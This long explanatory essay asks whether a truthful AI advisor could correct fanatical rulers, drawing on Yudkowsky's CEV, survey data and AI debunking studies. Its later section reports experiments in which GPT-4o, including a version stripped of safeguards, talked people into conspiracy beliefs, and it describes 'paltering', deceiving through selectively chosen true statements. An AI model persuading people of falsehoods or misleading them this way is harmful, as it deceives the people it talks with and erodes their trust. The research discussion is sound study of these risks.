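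In 2007 Ginges, Atran and two colleagues published experiments with Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. They asked the settlers to consider a peace deal in which Israel would give up nearly all of that land. Some settlers read a version that added a large annual American payment to Israel for a century. In another version, the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. Among settlers who treated the land as sacred, the money increased anger at the deal and support for violence against it, while the Palestinians' concession reduced both. The researchers found a similar pattern among the Palestinians.

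An advisor could make such a ruler angrier by calculating the benefits of compromise, even if its figures were accurate. He already knows that his cause requires sacrifices, and he may be insulted by the suggestion that he trade it for something else. Telling him what the other side has given up might help more, if it really has given something up. But the settlers who considered the improved deal still regarded the land as sacred, even though they objected less to that particular deal.

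Sacred values can depend on factual beliefs. A man may refuse to give up a hill because he believes God promised it to his ancestors. But if he has been taught that even considering a trade is a betrayal, he is unlikely to want anyone to investigate whether God made that promise.

### Yudkowsky's careful terrorists

Philosophers mostly used the fully informed self to explain what "good" means. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a similar idea as the goal of a superintelligent AI. In what he called poetic terms, the AI should act on the wishes humanity would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were ...", where those wishes agree.

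He explains the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A would follow his instruction but wouldn't give him what he wants.

Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, and says he wants to because Steve hurts people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and has made up the justification. But Fred also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, and hopes to become a person who hates no one. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred really wants. This conclusion depends on Fred's wish to be a different sort of man, not on any fact about Steve. The same reasoning would not apply to a murderer who is proud of his hatred.

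Yudkowsky recognises that people could abuse such judgments about others. He writes that in ordinary life, a helpful person should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's true wishes better than Fred does. An honest advisor that respected this rule could tell a fanatic about the diamond, but it could not overrule him because of what he might want if he changed.

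People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built the first such AI. He first answered that they would fail technically and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Quran, just as well-meaning but careless university researchers might fill it with something equally pointless. He then supposed that the terrorists were brilliant enough to succeed. He thought they would still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women, but that to succeed they would have had to be unusually careful and afraid of their own mistakes.

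Yudkowsky imagines terrorists asking how they would advise an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence, so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam. He would refuse to follow the Quran, so they need more general advice that could correct errors he does not know he is making. They can expect him to accept it only if they would follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to have the AI work out what he would want if he knew more and had grown up further together with the rest of humanity. They would also ask him to include everyone in the world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. If they took their own advice, they would build the same AI that he would.

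The terrorists agree to this partly because they expect everyone to end up accepting Islam. Yudkowsky considers letting a person he calls the Last Judge look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts, with the power to switch it off, but remarks that he would not want the terrorists to discover "that we'll all end up as atheists". A truthful advisor would create this problem. If the programmers asked it where the process would lead and hated its honest forecast, they could shut the process down and write their doctrine into the AI directly.

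### The theocrat of 2040

Althaus and his co-authors reply that Yudkowsky's argument depends on a selection effect. The terrorists he imagines are humble because only humble people could have solved the problem, but a real group could steal the technology or adapt methods that others had developed. This is a strong reply, because copying a method doesn't require the caution and open mind that may be needed to discover it.

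To show what such an owner might want, they imagine the leader of a theocratic state who obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorism abroad. He has also allowed his men to rape female political prisoners before their execution, to make sure the women are damned. This last cruelty depends on a belief about who goes to heaven, but an ordinary sadist would not need such a belief to want to be cruel.

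The co-authors ask what an AI would do if it served this man's idealised preferences. To correct him, it would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had mostly been right. Nothing in his past suggests that he values the truth more than his doctrine. An AI acting in his interests might therefore spare him the pain and reshape the world to match his beliefs. They take this possibility seriously because fanatics have tried to make prophecies come true before. One of their examples is Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part to fulfil predictions in the Torah.

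A theocrat presumably thinks that his doctrine is true and wants to obey God. Yudkowsky's story about the diamond suggests that if God never gave the orders, a world rebuilt to look like scripture would not give the theocrat what he wanted, just as an empty box would not give Fred the diamond. Yudkowsky even considers a Fred who refuses to discuss whether he might be wrong about the box, yet would be bewildered to find it empty. He calls this Fred's wishes "muddled", meaning that they contradict one another, and does not say that the refusal should override his other wishes.

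Althaus and his co-authors point out that a theocrat may reject the idea that learning more should change his beliefs. To him, revising what God has said is heresy. He may wish to be more devout and unwavering, and have no interest in being better informed. Two parts of Yudkowsky's formula, "knew more" and "were more the people we wished we were", would then conflict.

The result could depend on whether the AI first gave the theocrat knowledge or first made him the man he wanted to be. He might no longer want to be devout once he knew more, but if the AI had already made him as devout as he wished, he might refuse the knowledge. Yudkowsky seems to favour starting with knowledge, since he suggests asking how people would define wisdom if they knew more. But he also wants the AI to consider only the desires that a person would want it to consider, and a fanatic could use that condition to exclude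 his own curiosity. Carlsmith worries about this circularity, because someone has to decide what counts as an improvement before the AI starts improving anyone, and if the theocrat owns the AI, he will probably decide.

The theocrat is an extreme case, but many ordinary people are also unsure that evidence should guide their beliefs. Althaus and his co-authors cite a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which 19.2% of participants leaned towards disagreeing with statements such as the claim that people should always consider evidence against their beliefs. In the World Values Survey, more than half of Iranian respondents and over 90% of Pakistani ones agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. People who agree with that statement in an interview would not necessarily refuse to learn whether a minority is plotting. But the answers suggest that an AI could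 not assume that everyone's deepest wish is to know the truth.

### Would people come to agree?

Optimists reply that moral disagreements would shrink if people had enough time and knowledge. Yudkowsky observes that moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he expects people to be horrified later by some practices that seem normal to them now. Many defenders of slavery relied on false claims about enslaved people. If there are moral truths, very capable thinkers might also discover them, much as mathematicians in different countries arrive at the same theorems.

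William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that most people are unlikely to both arrive at the right moral views and be motivated to act on them. Somebody could learn what is right and not care. And if there are no moral truths to find, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same views. Their argument is about people in general, but it applies strongly to a fanatic, whose values start out further from other people's and who is less willing to change them.

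They see more promise in compromise. People who continue to disagree could trade, each giving way on what matters less to them. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Althaus and his co-authors quote this example but doubt that compromise would work with fanatics. A Nazi who wants every Jew dead has nothing to offer Jews that would satisfy both sides, and someone who thinks compromise is a betrayal may refuse even a trade that would benefit him. The Nazi example is persuasive for a Nazi of Hare's type, but a ruler whose hatred depends on an imaginary plot might become much easier to bargain with once he stopped believing in it.

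As another safeguard, Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, not only those of its owner. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia-style account of the proposal, limits the AI to wishes that most existing people would share after this extrapolation. One unreformed theocrat would have little influence. Wishes would also count for more if people held them strongly and without contradiction, so a determined minority might block something that most people wanted only a little. That could protect a persecuted group, but it could also help fanatics, who want things very strongly.

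Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to be kind after extrapolation. The rest, whether selfish or sadistic, would not vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since no voter would be at risk. He thinks most people probably do have some wish to be better, but calls his evidence for this "worthless reasoning". He also refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI at the start, because he thinks this would amount to taking over the world. He relies instead on the Last Judge's power to switch the AI off.

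A fanatical ruler would have no reason to adopt any of this. He would ask his own advisor what he himself wants, without considering the wishes of several billion other people.

### Would people create hell if it didn't exist?

Few researchers have tried to measure how many people hold wishes as extreme as the theocrat's. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria. One question was whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. For a believer, this amounts to asking whether he would still want eternal punishment after learning that his religion was wrong about hell.

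The researchers counted only people who gave consistent answers to three questions. A respondent had to agree that people should create hell, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, and 19–25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the researchers asked instead whether respondents would create such a system themselves if they could, the ranges were 7–11% and 16–23%, respectively. Most people in China are not religious, so its high result suggests that people can want others to suffer forever without believing in hell.

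The data are poor, as the researchers acknowledge. They excluded nearly two-thirds of respondents. In Pakistan only 13% passed the checks, and even those who passed contradicted themselves. About 51% of them agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. The samples came from online panels and did not represent the countries' populations. In the United States, 39% of respondents from one recruitment service were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% from another. The American and British figures in the main comparison came from one service and the rest from the other, so differences between the panels could explain some of the gap between countries. Translation may also have changed the meaning of some questions.

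Participants may also have read the questions carelessly. The co-authors suspect that some were hurrying to earn money and took the hell question to mean roughly "Evil people: Yay or boo?" A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less punitive results. The percentages are too uncertain to show how many people would create a hell if they had the power. But they give some reason to doubt Hare's view that only a handful of people would hold on to a terrible ideal, although none of these respondents had to consider going to hell themselves.

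Wanting to create hell correlated weakly with sadism (0.25). The researchers chose a measure of sadism with no questions about whether people deserve to suffer, so the overlap does not come from similar wording. Wanting to create hell correlated a little more strongly (0.26 to 0.37) with several statements used to measure fanaticism, such as that some people, texts or traditions provide absolute truths and should never be doubted. A person could therefore support eternal punishment out of sadism, fanaticism or both, and the survey cannot separate these motives.

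No one gave the respondents new facts and asked them again, either. Researchers have done this for conspiracy theories, but not for the wish to punish people forever. The co-authors reject retribution partly because they think nobody has the kind of free will that would make a person deserve to suffer. If they are right, even the wish to punish people forever has a premise that someone could dispute. They also describe the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who does not believe in free will either. He opens his book *Behave* (2017) with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler. He knows the arguments against it well and still has the fantasy, but he is adamant that he would never want to act on it.

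## Can conversations with AI change the minds of committed believers?

For much of the 2010s, people who wanted to correct false beliefs worried that facts would only strengthen them, largely because of experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. Participants read mock news stories containing a misleading claim, and some versions also included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more convinced that it had. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. Like Festinger's theory of dissonance, it suggested that correcting a fanatical ruler might only strengthen his belief.

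Later researchers mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported that they had tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people, choosing polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that caused it. Nyhan has since argued that backfire cannot explain why political misperceptions last. But corrections that don't backfire can still fail to change beliefs. According to Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed*, a 2023 review of 25 studies found that most existing methods of changing conspiracy beliefs did not work.

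### Eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. People who believe the moon landings were faked often know a great deal about them, and each has their own favourite evidence. A language model can respond to whatever evidence a particular believer cites.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this by asking Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and give their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered 50 or higher. They randomly assigned 60% of participants to three rounds of written conversation with the model,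 which was given their reasons and told to talk them out of the theory. The others talked with it about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% among people who argued with the model about it. In the first of the two main studies, their belief fell 16.8 points more than the control group's, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. The researchers questioned participants from the first study again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound.

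In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while editors look into a problem. The authors had told the journal that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them. A mistake in merging code had also put stray rows into the public dataset, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. At the end of September the authors added corrected files to the paper's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analysis now includes 2,044 believers, down from the 2,190 reported in the paper. Belief still falls by about 20%, and the drop still lasts two months.

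The main result therefore held up after the correction, and it is more reassuring that other people have reproduced it. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had done so in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The paper's results for particular theories or kinds of people come from the original analysis, so it would be a mistake to rely on their exact figures.

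Some of those more detailed results concern the people who most resemble fanatics. Participants who called their theory extremely important to their worldview still moved, but only by about 6 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11). Those who believed nearly every conspiracy theory on a list of fifteen moved by about 9 points. Among people who thought fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, a belief closely tied to party loyalty, the effect was about 11 points. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI and public institutions.

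These numbers should encourage anyone who thought such people were unreachable. But the effect shrinks as the belief becomes more important to the believer, and a ruler who has built a state on his doctrine cares about it far more than anyone in the sample cared about the moon landings. The estimate for the most committed participants is too imprecise to show whether any effect would remain for someone that committed.

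### Most of them still believed

The psychologist Robbie Sutton objected that most participants still believed their theory at the end, and that the conversations had not changed their psychological needs. Some psychologists think people take up conspiracy theories to satisfy such needs, including the need for certainty or a sense of control.

The paper's own figures show that the first half of the objection is right. In the first study, 27.4% of participants who had argued with the model about their theory fell below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The other 72.6% still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as not.

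The second half is harder to judge. If an unmet need kept the belief going, one might expect the belief to return within a few weeks, but it didn't return over two months. People also didn't seem to replace the lost theory with another one. Their average belief in the fifteen listed theories, most of which the model had never discussed with them, fell by about 3 points and was still about 2.5 points lower two months later. These results count against the idea that needs make evidence useless, though they don't prove that needs are unimportant.

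Partly changing a ruler's mind may achieve little. Suppose he is 90% sure that the minority is plotting to kill him, and his advisor lowers this by a fifth, to 72%. Few heads of government would ignore a 72% chance of an assassination plot, and this one already thinks that plotters deserve to die. He might become willing to hold trials or wait for better evidence, which could save many lives, but he might also carry on as before. To make persecution look unjustified by his own standards, the advisor would have to lower his confidence much further. How much further depends on how many innocent people the ruler is willing to kill to be safe.

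### Why the conversations worked

If the participants had changed their minds only because the AI charmed them or seemed cleverer than they were, the experiment would provide little evidence that truth can persuade people.

In a follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, researchers gave 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. Belief fell when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. It also fell when the AI kept its answers short, or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. When they classified the AI's tactics, reasoning was the only kind that accounted for the change in belief, and most participants who felt persuaded gave the AI's evidence as the reason.

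*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a separate experiment with 955 people. It found that talking to an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought it was human, so the effect doesn't depend on special respect for machines.

These results suggest that a truthful AI advisor would lose little persuasiveness by laying out the evidence and leaving the ruler to draw his own conclusion instead of campaigning. It would not have to hide its purpose either. But a fanatical ruler might suspect that an enemy had tampered with the AI, which these participants had no reason to suspect.

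*Just the facts* also found larger effects in people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, which is roughly a willingness to seek out evidence against one's own views and take it seriously. Full fanatics have very little of this willingness, more or less by definition. The experiment cannot show that the effect would disappear in someone with none, but the trend weakens the argument that AI conversations could change fanatics' minds.

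The 2024 paper offers another clue about the role of evidence. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of drug experiments. The model was instructed to argue them out of it too, but their belief did not fall. This group was too small to give a useful estimate by itself (the confidence interval runs from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise), although its difference from the other participants was statistically significant. A professional fact-checker also rated 128 of the model's claims from sample conversations and found 127 true and one misleading. If it is harder to talk people out of true beliefs, a ruler who is right about forty armed men in the hills might keep that belief and still give up the rest.

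### Beliefs about Jews and feelings about Jews

Most of the conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiment had little to do with hating anyone. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the same method on antisemitic theories, which are much closer to the beliefs that fanatics have killed for. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the results.

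In January 2025 the researchers recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six such theories, for instance that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. A control group discussed working from home with the same model. A third group read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no supporting argument. This group also received a strong hint about which answer the researchers wanted, so if people were only being polite, its ratings should have fallen too.

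The conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group, or 16%, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare warning. The effect was about the same as for ordinary conspiracy theories, so centuries of prejudice do not seem to have made these beliefs impossible to change. Participants also gave widely varying reasons for their beliefs. Among people who believed that a plot exists to replace white Christians with immigrants, 60% of the supporting claims came from only one participant each. A leaflet could not have answered all of these claims, but a model can try to answer the ones each person gives.

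Participants rated their belief at about 82 on average before the conversation, 67 afterwards, and 70 a month later. By then the gap between them and the control group had roughly halved, mostly because belief in the control group had drifted down on its own. The typical participant still thought the theory was probably true after the debunking. The conversation also worked less well on those who believed most of the theories and on those who liked Jews least.

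The researchers then looked at whether people's feelings had changed along with their beliefs. This bears on the fifth step of the hopeful argument, that a ruler's aims will change once his beliefs do. All participants had rated how favourably they saw Jews, also from 0 to 100. On average, the conversation did not significantly change this rating. But many participants had already seen Jews favourably, despite their beliefs. Among the 266 who had started below 50, the rating rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group, an increase of 25%.

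That rise is the study's most interesting result for the hopeful argument. The AI had argued about facts, without appealing to empathy, and people who disliked Jews came to dislike them somewhat less, so at least part of their hostility seems to have rested on a factual premise. But they remained hostile. If 7.3 points amount to a quarter of the original rating, it rose only from about 29 to about 37. The change may not have lasted, either. The researchers estimate that about half of it remained after a month, but when they compared the groups directly at that point, they found no significant difference in feelings. They attribute this to the small number of people, which is plausible, but whether the change lasted remains unknown.

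Corrections can also fully change people's factual beliefs without weakening their loyalty. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. His supporters readily accepted the corrections but supported him just as strongly afterward, so their support evidently didn't depend on those claims. A follower who learns that his leader was wrong about a plot could likewise stay loyal.

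### Plots that are still in the news

The theories in the 2024 experiment were mostly old, and the model's training data included decades of debunking. But a ruler usually hears about a plot while it is supposedly under way, before anyone has had time to investigate.

The same researchers therefore tried the method on two fresh events. The preprint *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes the first experiment, for which they recruited 789 American adults in the days after a gunman tried to kill Trump in July 2024. They ran the second after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Across both experiments, 1,514 believers took part, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. Some talked with Google's Gemini models for at least five rounds, some read a sheet of fifteen sourced facts,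 and the rest talked about cats and dogs.

The conversation lowered belief by about 7 points, roughly half the effect found in the earlier experiments. Cornell University reported that it was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. When little was known, the AI mostly warned people against jumping to conclusions and asked them to question their evidence. It argued from the facts when more was known.

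So an advisor can be useful even when the honest answer is "nobody knows yet". But a ruler may find that answer hard to accept, because he has to decide today whether to arrest the suspects. If he believes that waiting could get him killed, uncertainty about the plot may frighten him into acting.

The researchers also checked whether people became more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory. Another man tried to kill Trump two months after the first attempt, and those who had talked with the AI about the first had about half the odds of believing that the authorities would hide the truth about the second. A similar check after the Kirk experiment was inconclusive. If a conversation about one plot did make people more careful about the next, it would matter a great deal for a ruler who keeps finding new plots, but one positive result out of two is weak evidence.

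### The same skill works for falsehoods

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to argue for the truth. But in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 American participants to each choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to argue either for or against it.

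In the first of three studies, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed by further training. It raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that was not significant. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, and the participant told the AI that everyone needed to stand up and help. In the second study, the researchers used the public version of GPT-4o with its safeguards in place and got nearly the same results. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against.

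So truth had no advantage on average, but it more often produced very large changes. In the first study, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. An advisor to a ruler has only one person to convince, so the chance of a very large change may matter more than the average. But people who talked to the misleading AI found its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and they came away trusting AI more than the other participants did.

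In the third study, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.2 points, while arguments for them raised belief by only 4.8 points. When assigned to promote a theory, the model failed to do so about 15% of the time. Often it started out promoting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it laid out the accurate facts. Even when the model kept promoting the theory, its effect was 67% smaller than in the second study.

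The instruction did not make the model harmless. A speaker can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make, a practice the researchers call paltering. An advisor could tell a ruler, accurately, that three members of the minority had bought fertiliser, that one of them had a cousin in the army, and that the police had found a map in a fourth man's house. A truthful AI could in this way strengthen his belief that the minority is plotting, and a standard that judges AI systems sentence by sentence would not detect the deception.

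The experiment also showed that the model's persuasion could be reversed. After the model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started in the first study, and about 3 points below in the second. But these beliefs were only minutes old, so we can't assume that correction would work as well on a doctrine that someone has recited since school.

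Honesty may still put an advisor at a disadvantage against a competitor built without regard for accuracy. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The models persuaded most when they packed their answers with factual claims. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and choosing the right instructions increased it by up to 27%. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, apparently because models pushed to make more factual claims start making false ones.

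This seems to contradict the third study, in which accuracy barely weakened the case against conspiracy theories. The most likely explanation is that an honest model has plenty of evidence to use against most conspiracy theories, while political issues are more evenly balanced. An honest advisor with good records should be able to compete well on a question such as whether the minority is plotting. It would be much weaker where there is little evidence, as with many of a doctrine's most important claims.

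### From paid volunteers to people who have killed

None of these experiments recruited members of a violent movement. Costello and colleagues wrote that it was not yet known whether AI conversations would work even on people who take part in conspiracy groups or attend their events.

The typical participant was an American who took an online survey of about half an hour for a small payment. If he changed his mind about the moon landings, he gave up a theory and perhaps a little pride, and nobody he knew heard about it. Motivated reasoning would be much stronger in a militia commander who had shot prisoners because he believed they were traitors. To accept the same kind of correction, he would have to conclude that he murdered innocent people. His friends shot prisoners too and may regard his doubts as treason, so he could lose his income and safety as well as his good opinion of himself.

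A committed believer would also have to be willing to talk to the AI. The volunteers had agreed to take part before they knew what the conversation would be about. Costello and colleagues think it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. Rabb and colleagues worry that some would see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

People who report less belief in a theory may still act as before. The 2024 experiment asked participants what they intended to do but did not track what they did. Afterwards, they said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to argue with other believers. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly, though few had wanted to protest in the first place.

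In some ways the experiments may understate what an advisor could achieve. The participants in 2024 had a single conversation of about eight minutes with a model that is now old. A ruler's AI could talk to him every morning for years, with access to the police files and everything he had said before. But nobody knows whether further conversations would add much to the effect of the first.

Governments and charities have long tried to persuade people away from violent movements without AI, with mixed results. Some publish counter-narratives, which are messages meant to answer extremist propaganda. Sarah Carthy and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of these messages in 2020 and found some effect on attitudes that may lead towards violence, such as hostility to other groups, but no clear effect on people's intention to act violently. In the same year, Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues found in an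 experiment that counter-narratives reduced support for Islamic State, but not among the people they were meant to reach.

Deradicalisation programmes deal with people who have fought. After Sri Lanka defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009, it put thousands of surrendered fighters through rehabilitation with job training, education and counselling. David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues found that detainees in the full programme became less extreme over a year than those who received a minimal version. However, the study did not assign detainees at random, and prisoners have an obvious reason to tell researchers what the government wants to hear. The programme also relied mainly on giving detainees another way to feel that their lives mattered, so if it worked, correcting false beliefs was hardly the reason.

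Yemen tried something closer to a truthful advisor. From 2002, a judge named Hamoud al-Hitar debated the Quran with imprisoned jihadists, and both sides agreed to accept whichever view had the better argument from scripture. Yemen released several hundred of the prisoners, some of whom reportedly went on to fight in Iraq. Nasser al-Bahri, a former bodyguard of Osama bin Laden who had taken part, later said the prisoners had simply known how to get out of jail.

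In Egypt, some leaders who had ordered killings did later reject their own arguments for them. Their organization, the Islamic Group (al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya), murdered policemen, Christians and tourists in the 1990s. Its imprisoned leaders declared a ceasefire in 1997, and from 2002 they published a series of books arguing from Islamic law that the campaign had been wrong. They kept their faith and much of their politics, but rejected the reasoning they had used to decide whom they could kill. This is the kind of correction from within a doctrine that one might hope for from a truthful AI. But by the time the first books came out, the leaders had spent about twenty years in prison, the state had crushed their campaign, and giving up violence was their best chance of release.

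## Would a ruler listen to an advisor who contradicts his doctrine?

The Egyptian leaders rejected their own arguments after they had lost and been imprisoned. A ruler still in power can ignore unwelcome information, hide it, or punish whoever brought it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all received accurate information that contradicted what they had told their followers.

### Hitler, Goebbels and the *Protocols*

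The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, first published in Russia in 1903, claims to record a meeting where Jewish leaders planned to take over the world. In August 1921 Philip Graves, a correspondent for the London *Times*, showed that much of it was copied from an 1864 French satire on Napoleon III, which had nothing to do with Jews. He printed passages from the two books side by side so readers could check.

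The exposure of the *Protocols* as a forgery came early enough to have made a difference. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's article *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the Nazi ideologue Alfred Rosenberg introduced Hitler to the book in the early 1920s, while Hitler was still developing his worldview. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler argued that the repeated reports of forgery in the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal newspaper he considered Jewish, were the best proof that the book was genuine. He did not care which Jew had written it, since he thought events were confirming what it said.

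Joseph Goebbels, later Hitler's propaganda minister, did accept that the *Protocols* were a forgery. He reasoned in his diary in April 1924 that Jews would not have been stupid enough to let such a document get out, but he still believed in its "inner" truth. In *Believing in "Inner Truth"*, Randall Bytwerk (2015) found that most leading Nazis also realised the document was spurious, but they were already convinced of the conspiracy and found the book useful for persuading other people. The party was still printing it in 1938, three years after a Swiss court fined two Nazi leaders for circulating a German edition.

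It is unclear whether Hitler knew the *Protocols* was not factual. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum states that he and other top Nazis knew, while a note on Calvin University's website says that he took the book seriously. In May 1943 Goebbels wrote in his diary that Hitler considered it absolutely genuine. The diary entry is hard to reconcile with the museum's statement, unless Hitler was deceiving his own propaganda minister.

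Goebbels already believed the *Protocols* were forged, so an advisor who told him so would not have changed his mind about Jews. The advisor would have had to refute his belief in a Jewish conspiracy, and he thought he saw fresh evidence of one in the news every day.

### Stalin's census

In 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million, and the next year he boasted that it was growing by about three million a year. At that rate, the population should have been about 177 million by the census of 6 January 1937. On 11 February the head of the statistics office, Ivan Kraval', gave the preliminary results to Stalin and to Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government. His *Report on the Census* (1937) put the population at only 162 million.

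The shortfall arose partly because official estimates had been too high for years and the birth rate had been falling. But as *The Soviet Population and the Censuses of 1937 and 1939* explains, it also reflected the enormous death toll of the 1933 famine, which the government had concealed from the public. The census takers had also asked about religion. After nearly twenty years of official atheism, more than half of the adults who answered said they were believers.

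The government suppressed the results. In September the party newspaper, *Pravda*, published an official statement blaming "crude violations of the principles of statistical science", according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Lost Census*. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* reports that the state executed three successive heads of the statistics office, including Kraval', between 1937 and 1939 and arrested many other statisticians. A new census in 1939 omitted the question about religion and produced a population of 170 million, partly through direct falsification. Stalin announced this figure at a party congress, evidently before the results had reached him.

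Kraval's report probably did not surprise Stalin much, because the secret police had told Stalin about the famine while it was happening. He may have suppressed the census simply because it contradicted what he had said in public, in which case an honest advisor could have told him little he did not already know. He may also have believed that saboteurs in the statistics office had deliberately missed people. If so, an advisor who confirmed the count would have looked to him like another saboteur.

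### Mao and his defence minister

By July 1959, when Chinese leaders met at Lushan, the Great Leap Forward had begun to cause famine. Local officials had reported huge harvests that did not exist. According to an account from San José State University, Mao had visited his home town to find out the truth, but even there people misled him.

Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, knew about the hunger. He had fought alongside Mao for decades and commanded the Chinese army in Korea. On 14 July he wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements, then listed its failures and blamed some of them on "petty-bourgeois fanaticism".

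Mao had Peng's letter printed and handed out to the conference. He replied nine days later in *Speech at the Lushan Conference* (Mao, 1959), where he criticised comrades who "don't want to hear bad things, only good things" and advised them to listen. He admitted that the campaign to smelt steel in backyard furnaces had caused chaos on a grand scale, and he accepted responsibility for it. But he treated Peng's criticism as an attack on the party. The leadership condemned Peng and his supporters as an anti-party group, and Peng lost his post.

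Mao might have changed course if Peng had not criticized the Great Leap Forward. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun write in *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959* that he seemed ready to make significant changes to the Leap early in the meeting, but that the party ended up united entirely on his terms. Time's *No Dissent* also recalls an expectation that the leaders would moderate their policies. After the conference, officials hunted for people who shared Peng's views, and the famine got worse in 1960.

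Peng was a bad messenger in some ways. He commanded the army and had recently met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was criticising China's communes at about the same time, so Mao could see the letter as part of a plot. An AI could have made the same points without commanding an army, though a suspicious ruler might still ask which country had built it.

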